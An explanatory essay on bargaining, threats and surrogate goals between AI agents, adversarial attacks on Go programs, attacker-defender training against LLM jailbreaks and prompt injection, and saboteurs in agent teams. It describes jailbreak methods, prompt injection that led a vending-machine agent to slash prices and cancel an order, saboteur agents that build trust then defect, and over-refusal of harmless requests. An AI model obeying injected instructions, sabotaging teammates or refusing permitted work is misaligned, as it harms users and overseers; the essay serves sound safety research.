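The hardest part of making a threat work is getting the target to believe it. Once the company has refused, the rival gains nothing by spending the 100. As Clifton explains, a threat made only once between rational players therefore isn't credible, and the target refuses. A threatener can get around this by building a reputation for following through, or by removing its own option to back down. Some threateners would also punish a refusal even if doing so left them worse off. People make a similar choice in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They often reject unfair offers, even though accepting would leave them richer.

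### Giving in, refusing and committing first

An agent that always gives in to threats never loses the 500, but a rival that knows this can repeatedly demand up to 500 without ever having to carry out a threat. An agent that always refuses is safe from a rival that knows its policy and hasn't yet committed to carrying out its threat, but it still loses 500 to a rival that doubts the policy or has already committed.

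Chicken has the same problem. Always swerving avoids crashes but gives every opponent a reason to drive on. Always driving on does worse the more drivers adopt it, because two such drivers crash and get −10 each.

In a game of chicken, a driver can make the other swerve by committing first to drive straight, so each has a reason to commit early and visibly. In Clifton's example, a driver does this by conspicuously throwing out the steering wheel. If both drivers do it at once, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes an AI version in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

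Making the commitments revocable might not help, because each AI may reason that its rival will demand more if the rival knows the AI will back down when their demands clash. Clifton points out that transparency may let an agent notice a rival's commitment before making its own, but it also gives agents more reason to commit, because their rivals can see the commitment.

Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. This works if both sides calculate the fair split in the same way, but they can still end up in conflict if they use different rules or estimate the stakes slightly differently.

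### Making failure less costly

Another approach reduces the damage when bargaining fails, without changing the dispute itself. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war 60% of the time, and war would do 30 in damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 30 on average to the first country and 10 to the second. A lottery for the territory with the same odds would be worth 60 and 40. Clifton notes that the countries would have to agree on the odds, perhaps by using a simulator that both trust.

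This is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement leaves no player worse off. It is safe if this is certain even when nobody knows how the players would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) illustrates the idea with two countries that want the same desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other representative does, so both raise one, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war.

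The countries can instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a choice with the same structure as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, and never use an action that is always worse than another. Under these assumptions, the representatives have a harmless standoff whenever they would have gone to war, and all the other outcomes are at least as good as before. The countries can therefore give these instructions without knowing how likely war was.

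Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise one could profit by sending an army. Programs that read each other's code can enforce this condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium, provided that the original way of playing gives each player at least as much as it could still get if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

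### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a player gives its agent to draw threats away from what the player really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea, and Tobias Baumann published it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, an agent starts to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening someone's life.

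In the advertising example, the company could make its agent care as much about the rival burning 100 of its own money as about the rival spending 100 on negative advertising. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat if the agent refuses.

| | Agent gives in (60%) | Agent refuses (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, threatened with advertising | −200 | −500 | −320 |
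| Company, threatened with burnt money | −200 | 0 | −120 |
| Rival, making either threat | +200 | −100 | +80 |

The company's expected loss falls from 320 to 120, and the rival still expects to gain 80. A surrogate goal only removes the damage from threats that fail. It doesn't stop extortion, since the company still loses the market 60% of the time.

For this to work, the agent has to react to the surrogate threat exactly as it would to the original. Suppose the company made its agent refuse more often, since burnt money does the company no harm. If the agent then gave in only 30% of the time, the rival would expect to lose 10 by making the surrogate threat and would go back to advertising. If the agent gave in more often than before, the rival would gain more from threats and so have more reason to make them.

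The rival also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Baumann notes that an agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. So it is easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal into an AI system from the start. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises whose violation others can detect by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

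A company that can make credible commitments could instead commit to refusing every threat. But Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that players may retaliate against a commitment that leaves them worse off, just as people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. A surrogate goal doesn't reduce what the rival expects to gain, so it gives the rival no such reason to retaliate.

### When players expect to win

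Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach is designed for players who can't put probabilities on how their representatives will play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether players who do have such probabilities, and who maximise their expected payoff, would also choose safe Pareto improvements. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting, which takes place only if both pick the same slot:

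| Slots picked | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each player may think the other's program will probably give way to one that never compromises. If both do, they submit programs that always choose their own favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

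DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program *renegotiate*. If the other program also renegotiates, each works out what outcome their original strategies would produce. If that outcome is wasteful, they switch to a better one that both accept. Otherwise, they keep the original. Players can renegotiate without lowering their original demands. If players are certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each does at least as well with such a program as without one.

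Slots 1 and 2 are both better than no meeting, so the players could still disagree about which to accept. Each program therefore announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap.

The resulting guarantee is each player's *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them, and each player's lowest payoff among them is 1. Each player is therefore guaranteed at least 1, which both could get by meeting in slot 3.

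In Chicken, the corresponding payoff is −1, which a driver gets by swerving while the other drives on. Two drivers who would have crashed can replace the crash with a lottery worth −1 to each, such as a 90% chance that both swerve and a 10% chance that they crash. A more generous fallback could encourage aggression. If clashing demands always led both drivers to swerve, a driver whose opponent insisted would get 0 by insisting too and −1 by giving way. With a fallback of −1, the driver would get −1 either way.

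DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may do no better than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. Their proof also assumes that players read each other's code perfectly, know all the payoffs, choose their programs independently and are certain that others won't respond to their fallback offers by becoming more aggressive. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since pointed out that the algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the same kind, however aggressive, so an opponent has little to lose by pushing harder. The group expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't confirmed it.

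### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money baking pineapple pizzas.

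They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the matching ordinary threats.
- A three-step process uses separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one and answer the rewritten version.
- The same three-step process uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

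In the three-step process, the model that answers never sees the surrogate threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burnt money is harmless. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. To check for side effects, they measured how much the model's choices changed in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

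| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Typical change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering directly | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step process with fine-tuned rewriting also made responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary threats far better than the prompt did. The three-step process had the fewest side effects because it handles a message normally unless it detects a surrogate threat. The prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on benchmarks of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

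The fine-tuning results come from a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained in April 2024, two years before they published the paper. That model often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable three-step answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. This makes it hard to compare the two best methods on the same model.

The starting behaviour was partly artificial too, because the researchers wrote prompts to correct two tendencies. Some models tended never to give in to any threat, which would make a surrogate goal trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The experiments had no threatener choosing between the two threats, so they show that a model can respond in the required way, but not that a rival would redirect its threats as a result.

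### Objections and replies

The rival may ignore the surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the result is no worse than before, because the agent still cares about its original goals and responds to threats against them as usual. The rival might also have no preference between the two threats, since both bring it the same expected gain. Clifton's solution is to let the rival burn slightly less to carry out the surrogate threat. Burning 99 instead of 100 raises its expected gain from 80 to 80.4. Alternatively, the agent could give in slightly less often to the original threat, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this changes how it treats rivals that don't know about the surrogate goal.

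A threatener might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no limit on how bad the outcome can get, for example one where a larger platinum sphere is worse. The threatener can then increase the pressure by threatening a larger sphere instead of also threatening the original goal.

A surrogate goal may lead to more threats if burning money carries less legal or reputational risk than doing real harm. Baumann proposes choosing a surrogate threat that is as attractive to threateners as the original. This is difficult because threateners differ and know their own costs better than the target does. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem.

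Suppose the agent still gives in 60% of the time, and real advertising would cost one rival 350 because of likely lawsuits. That rival would expect to lose 20 by threatening to advertise, so it would leave the company alone. If it could threaten to burn 100 instead, it would expect to gain 80, and the company would lose an average of 120 instead of nothing. A rival that could advertise for 20 would expect to gain 112 from the original threat, so the surrogate goal wouldn't deflect that threat.

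The player with the surrogate goal may also become more aggressive, because failed bargaining now harms it less. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects others to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if their acceptance doesn't lead to higher demands. A proposed safeguard is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side accepts the improvement. But an agent could follow this rule by demanding 60% from everyone, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse the improvement. A stricter rule would also forbid that. Adopting the surrogate goal before making demands might help, because the agent setting the demands would then care about the threats they provoke.

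The surrogate goal may affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. Baumann suggests choosing a goal that almost never comes up otherwise, or making the goal take effect only in response to a threat. The second option requires the agent to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which he considers difficult. In the language-model experiments, the three-step process handled a simple version of this task with few side effects.

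An agent that cares about its surrogate goal also has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, and so on. Clifton notes that each new goal must be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it would with a single surrogate goal. Baumann suggests that the agent commit to not changing its goals again, though he isn't sure this is a satisfactory solution.

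Even if a safe Pareto improvement is better than the players' original strategies, some other strategy, such as refusing outright, might be better for one of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the "justification gap". DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close it by letting players start from any program and showing that adding renegotiation doesn't make them worse off, given the players' assumptions about each other.

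Real disputes also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a company that could answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one, but would have no obvious equivalent response if the rival burned money instead. A threat may also involve a third party that the surrogate version would not. It is then unclear what "responding in the same way" means, so designers have no clear target for training or testing an agent.

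## Withstanding opponents trained to find weaknesses

An opponent can exploit an agent without threats by finding a situation that the agent handles badly. The agent's average results are poor evidence of such weaknesses. Suppose an agent beats 999 of 1,000 possible opponents and always loses to the last one. It wins 99.9% of its games if it meets them all equally often, and none if it meets only the last one. Its exploitability depends only on how it does against that last opponent.

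In a small game, an agent can find its worst opponent by searching every possible reply, as Li and Huang's poker agent did to certify its strategies. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no computer can finish that search. Researchers can instead use an adversarial policy, an agent trained only to beat one particular victim. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

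In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so it keeps meeting an opponent that punishes its mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit in a two-player zero-sum game. But a real program practises only the kinds of position that two copies of it tend to reach, so it may still have weaknesses in other positions.

### The attack on KataGo

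In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how play might continue. Researchers measure the depth of this search in *visits* per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against it as follows:

1. They froze KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.
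2. The adversary started with a random network and played KataGo over and over. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate its victim.
3. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does.
4. The adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or one that searched more.

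The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result.

When the researchers repeated the attack, the new adversary found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late. This *cyclic* attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

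If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. A program that loses 97% of its games averages −0.94, so its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary because it is a poor Go player. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

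### Three defences that failed

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. This happened even though Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust agent: the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and experts can explain the cyclic attack to a beginner.

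KataGo's developer had already tried training on attacked positions. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions taken from the cyclic attack. The original adversary won no games against the retrained program, but further training raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. Another adversary, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, learned instead to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the newer attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained a further cyclic adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even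 at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also ran a nine-round arms race, in each round training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each new KataGo beat the earlier adversaries almost every time, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained outside the arms race with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

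The remaining defence was to replace the type of neural network. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board starting from small neighbourhoods of points, and this design might have caused the weakness. The researchers therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate any part of the board to any other. It played just below superhuman level, but the original cyclic attack still worked on it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website's main page.

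Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a rule for judging which groups are safe that works for ordinary shapes but fails for rings, and its copies never exploit the mistake because they make it too. The arms race didn't fix the rule. Its adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch, though the differences hardly matter to a human.

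Since 2024, developers have extended the arms race between attackers and defenders to language models, which are much more capable and which companies have spent far more to train.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers disguise such requests to get past the training. Developers usually collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them and wait for new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues instead train the attacker and the defender at the same time in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025).

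In their game, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender responds once. A trained network called a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal always scores 0. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. Suppose the two players are at equilibrium but some prompt draws an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. The attacker can't gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so the score must already be −1. But then the defender would gain by refusing everything, which scores 0, so the players weren't at an equilibrium.

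In other words, refusing makes the defender's security value at least 0, and any equilibrium strategy secures that value.

The proof treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a defender that randomises, the proof shows only that its *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful request, which the defender refuses, and never sends a harmless question on which a helpful answer scores 1 and an unsafe answer scores −1. The defender could answer that question helpfully half of the time and unsafely the other half, for an average of 0. This is an equilibrium, because the attacker would gain nothing by switching to the question, and the unsafe answers don't lower the defender's score while the question is never sent.

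Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *MAGIC* by using the order of play. The defender sees the prompt before it responds, so they require its response to be the best one for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. This is subgame perfection, the same condition that makes a threat of punishment credible in a repeated game. If each prompt has a safe fallback response that scores at least 0, every response the defender might give is at least as good as that fallback, so the guarantee covers each response and not just the average.

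But the defender trains only on the prompts that the attacker generates. Its responses to other prompts depend on how well it generalises, and KataGo generalised badly from its practice games to positions with ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Why refusing everything is not enough

A model that refuses every request satisfies the theorem's conclusion without any training. To keep the defender useful, Liu and colleagues also give the attacker harmless requests to disguise as harmful ones. The attacker wins if the defender refuses one of these, and the defender wins if it answers safely.

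The full training also uses other rewards, such as one for the attacker when it keeps the original meaning of the request it rewrites. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on which strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem then holds unchanged. But one limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the proof's fallback is a defender that refuses everything. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses all harmful requests and safely answers all the others, which is the kind of defender the game is meant to produce.

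### Separate models and different rewards

Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted to is by definition unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues add that the two roles push the same weights in opposite directions. The latter two groups train a separate model for each role.

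Paulus and colleagues also drop the zero-sum reward. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the attacker gets no reward for causing gibberish.

The theorem for zero-sum games no longer applies to this version. Paulus and colleagues prove that their version has exactly one equilibrium, because each player also receives a penalty for drifting from its original model. Because of that penalty, unsafe responses remain possible at the equilibrium, though they can be very rare. Under their formula, the odds of an unsafe response relative to a safe one fall by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward and β is the weight of the penalty. A gap of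 1 corresponds to a judge that prefers the safe response in 73% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the value they use, that gap cuts the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

Their judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at giving scores. The models that generate the training games are running averages of recent versions, not the latest versions themselves. To see which changes mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested each defender on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model:

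| Defender | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% |
| Trained with Liu and colleagues' method | 41.1% |
| Full method of Paulus and colleagues | 8.5% |
| Same, but the attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 16.6% |
| Same, but the judge scores each response separately | 30.8% |
| Same, but without averaging over recent versions | 49.5% |

The defender did worse without a learning attacker, but the other two changes mattered more. Averaging may help because a defender that trains only against the newest attacker can overreact to it and neglect the earlier ones, much as two learners in matching pennies keep cycling as each responds to the other.

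Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests that the game improves helpfulness more than safety. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, without an attacker, gave harmful responses to 12.7% of the disguised requests, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the full method answered 96.8%. Every simplified version they tried blocked more attacks than the full method but also refused more harmless requests.

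The method of Paulus and colleagues also made models answer fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. Their Qwen model answered 94.4% of these requests after training, down from 100%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%.

### Attackers that the defender never met

The Go defences all beat the adversaries they had trained against, so the useful test is a different attacker. The researchers used several published attack programs. PAIR has a language model rewrite a refused request again and again until one version works. GCG searches for a string of characters, usually unreadable, that makes a harmful answer more likely. X-Teaming plans conversations that lead to the harmful request over several turns. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B before and after training:

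| Study | PAIR | GCG | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% → 18.5% | not tested | 88% → 80% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% → 7.2% | 61.6% → 25.3% | not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% → 25.3% | 43.9% → 11.3% | 94.9% → 85.4% |

The studies used different judges and settings, so only the change within each cell is meaningful. PAIR's success rate against the defender that Liu and colleagues trained was 18.5% in their own tests, 37.2% in those of Paulus and colleagues and 31.9% in those of Wen and colleagues.

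In each study, training helped against every attack, but it helped least against attacks unlike those in the training game. Liu and colleagues' attacker sends one prompt and gets one response, and after training, attacks spread over several turns still succeeded against their three Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time. Paulus and colleagues limited their attacker to readable text, and after training, GCG's mostly unreadable strings were still more than three times as successful as PAIR's rewritten requests.

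A defender also learns little from an attacker that repeats itself. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained an attacker alone and then trained it together with a defender. The defender's rate of harmful responses fell from 23.7% to 2.0% on a standard safety test, but only from 39.3% to 25.7% on a set of human-written role-playing attacks. The researchers suggest that the second drop was smaller because the attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two known remedies that make word choice more random, but the attacker kept the same strategy in different words.

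In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender trained too, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. Whether co-training keeps an attacker's tactics varied seems to depend on the details of training.

The attackers also improved quickly. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter attacker, given up to five turns, got OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to comply with about 90% of harmful requests. It also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three other models it had not encountered before. Models that had their safety training removed but had not practised against a defender did much worse as attackers, so most of this skill came from that practice.

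### The arms race at full scale

OpenAI has used this kind of training on its main products. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a GPT-5 model. They mainly studied *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text while working, such as a web page or an email, that contains instructions meant to take control of the agent.

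In each game, the attacker may change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It can test its attack on the defender many times before submitting a final version. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing its task.

An attacker trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many at once. In an early run with nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weak points. An attacker trained against a frozen defender became good at beating that defender but worse against others.

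The finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against every earlier GPT-5 model some of the time. On scenarios from a public competition, it found working attacks in more cases than the human competitors. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

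The researchers then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. They tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. It resisted all the human attacks from the competition. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

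This is the strongest defence against a capable attacker in any of these studies, but the Go defences passed a similar test. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adapt an attack to GPT-5.6 by trying it out, but its weights were not tuned to GPT-5.6's weaknesses. The defended Go programs also beat the adversaries from their training, but they lost to adversaries that trained further against the finished programs.

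Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or span several turns, and on requests for harmful content.

### How much the theorem helps

The theorem describes an equilibrium, and training doesn't reach one. The contest in Wen and colleagues' experiments gradually settled down, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium, but a contest also settles when the attacker stops finding new attacks. For example, KataGo's self-play had produced a stable, superhuman program long before anyone found the cyclic attack.

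Nobody can check a defender's exploitability directly, because there are too many possible attacks to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments, far more than there are positions in Go. A designer can only report that certain attackers failed after a certain amount of effort. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure a defence partly by how much computing power an adversary needs to beat it. In Go, an attacker needed between about 5% and 26% of the computing power the defender had used.

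A second difficulty is that "safe" in the theorem means "safe according to the reward model". If the reward model rates a dangerous answer as harmless, an attacker can get that answer and still lose the game, and an equilibrium defender has no reason to avoid giving it. Liu and colleagues tested for this by scoring their defender with judges not used in its training, and its scores still improved. They also found that a newer reward model improved 8 of 11 safety measures. These checks make it unlikely that the gains come only from exploiting one judge's errors, but they don't detect errors that all the judges share.

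The guarantee also covers only the moves that the game includes, so designers can strengthen a defence by taking moves away from the attacker. Wang and colleagues permanently ended the passing attack by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and the later adversary won without it. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds something similar for prompt injection. It rewrites attacks until they get past whatever defence is in place, so a filter that tries to recognise malicious text faces an attacker that always moves last. The two systems that held up best both restrict where an agent may get the details of its actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to send money only to an account that its user has named, so even a persuasive email couldn't get it to pay any other account.

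Such a rule doesn't need an equilibrium or a judge, but it protects only against the attacks it covers. For example, a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early did not protect it from the cyclic attack.

### When the opponent is on the team

In all these games, the defender knows which player is the opponent. But in a team, one member may be faulty or secretly hostile without the others knowing which one, or whether there is one.

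Suppose two robots move loads together. For each load, the team earns 3 points if both lift and 0 if one lets go, while a robot that works alone earns 1. Over ten loads, a robot that always works alone earns 10 points whatever its partner does. A robot that lifts with its partner until the partner first lets go, then works alone, earns 30 with an honest partner and 9 with a saboteur that lets go immediately. The second robot earns more on average unless the chance of a saboteur is above 20/21, or about 95%. A robot trained against the worst case would still work alone, because its training prepares it only for the saboteur.

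In 2023, Simin Li and colleagues proposed modeling a team as a Bayesian game in which each member's hidden type is either cooperative or adversarial. Each member learns a policy that depends on its current beliefs about the others, so it can work with those it trusts and protect itself from those it suspects. They proved that an equilibrium exists in which no cooperative member could do better even if it learned the others' types, and that this equilibrium is never worse than that of earlier methods that prepare for the worst case. They tested the method on small matrix games, a foraging game and battles in the video game StarCraft II.

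A saboteur can manipulate such beliefs over time. If the last load is worth 30 times as much as each of the others, the saboteur does best by helping with the first nine loads and letting go of the tenth. The robot that trusted it earns 27 points, compared with 38 if the saboteur had let go on the first load.

A saboteur can also disguise its sabotage as honest mistakes. Suppose 10% of members are saboteurs and honest members fail 5% of the time. If saboteurs fail half of the time, two failures in a row raise the probability that a member is a saboteur from 10% to 92%. If they fail only 10% of the time, they do twice as much damage as honest members, but ten failures in 100 tasks raise that probability only to about 47%.

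### How many faulty members a group can survive

Around 1980, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied a related problem as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all choose the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order. This is possible if and only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors, so four generals can tolerate one traitor and seven can tolerate two.

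Three generals can't tolerate even one traitor. Suppose Anna hears "attack" from the commander, and Ben tells her that the commander told him "retreat". Either Ben is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If Ben is the traitor, Anna must attack, because she has to follow a loyal commander. If the commander is the traitor, Anna sees the same messages, so she attacks then too. By the same reasoning, Ben retreats, and the two loyal generals have chosen different plans. If there is a fourth general, the three who receive orders can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority.

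The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. Ben could then show Anna the commander's signed order to retreat, which would expose the commander. Agents can use digital signatures in the same way, so a faulty member can't easily misreport what another wrote.

The members can still agree on a wrong answer. The theorem also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly and that the number of traitors stays below the limit. Teams of language models can break both assumptions. Members that are copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a single planted instruction may turn them all into traitors at once. GPT-Red's attacks on one model often failed on others, which suggests that a team of different models would be harder to turn all at once. An attacker could, however, prepare a separate attack for each model.

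Tests of language-model teams suggest that a team's organisation also affects how well it withstands faulty agents. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2024) planted such agents in teams that wrote code, solved maths problems, translated text and judged answers. Performance fell least in teams where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other. Teams recovered some of the lost performance when members could challenge one another's results, or when an extra agent inspected the messages.

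Suspicion harms a team whose members are all honest, as when Anthropic's three copies of one model mistook one another for saboteurs. A team trained or tested only against saboteurs can score well by distrusting everyone, just as a model tested only on harmful requests can score well by refusing everything.
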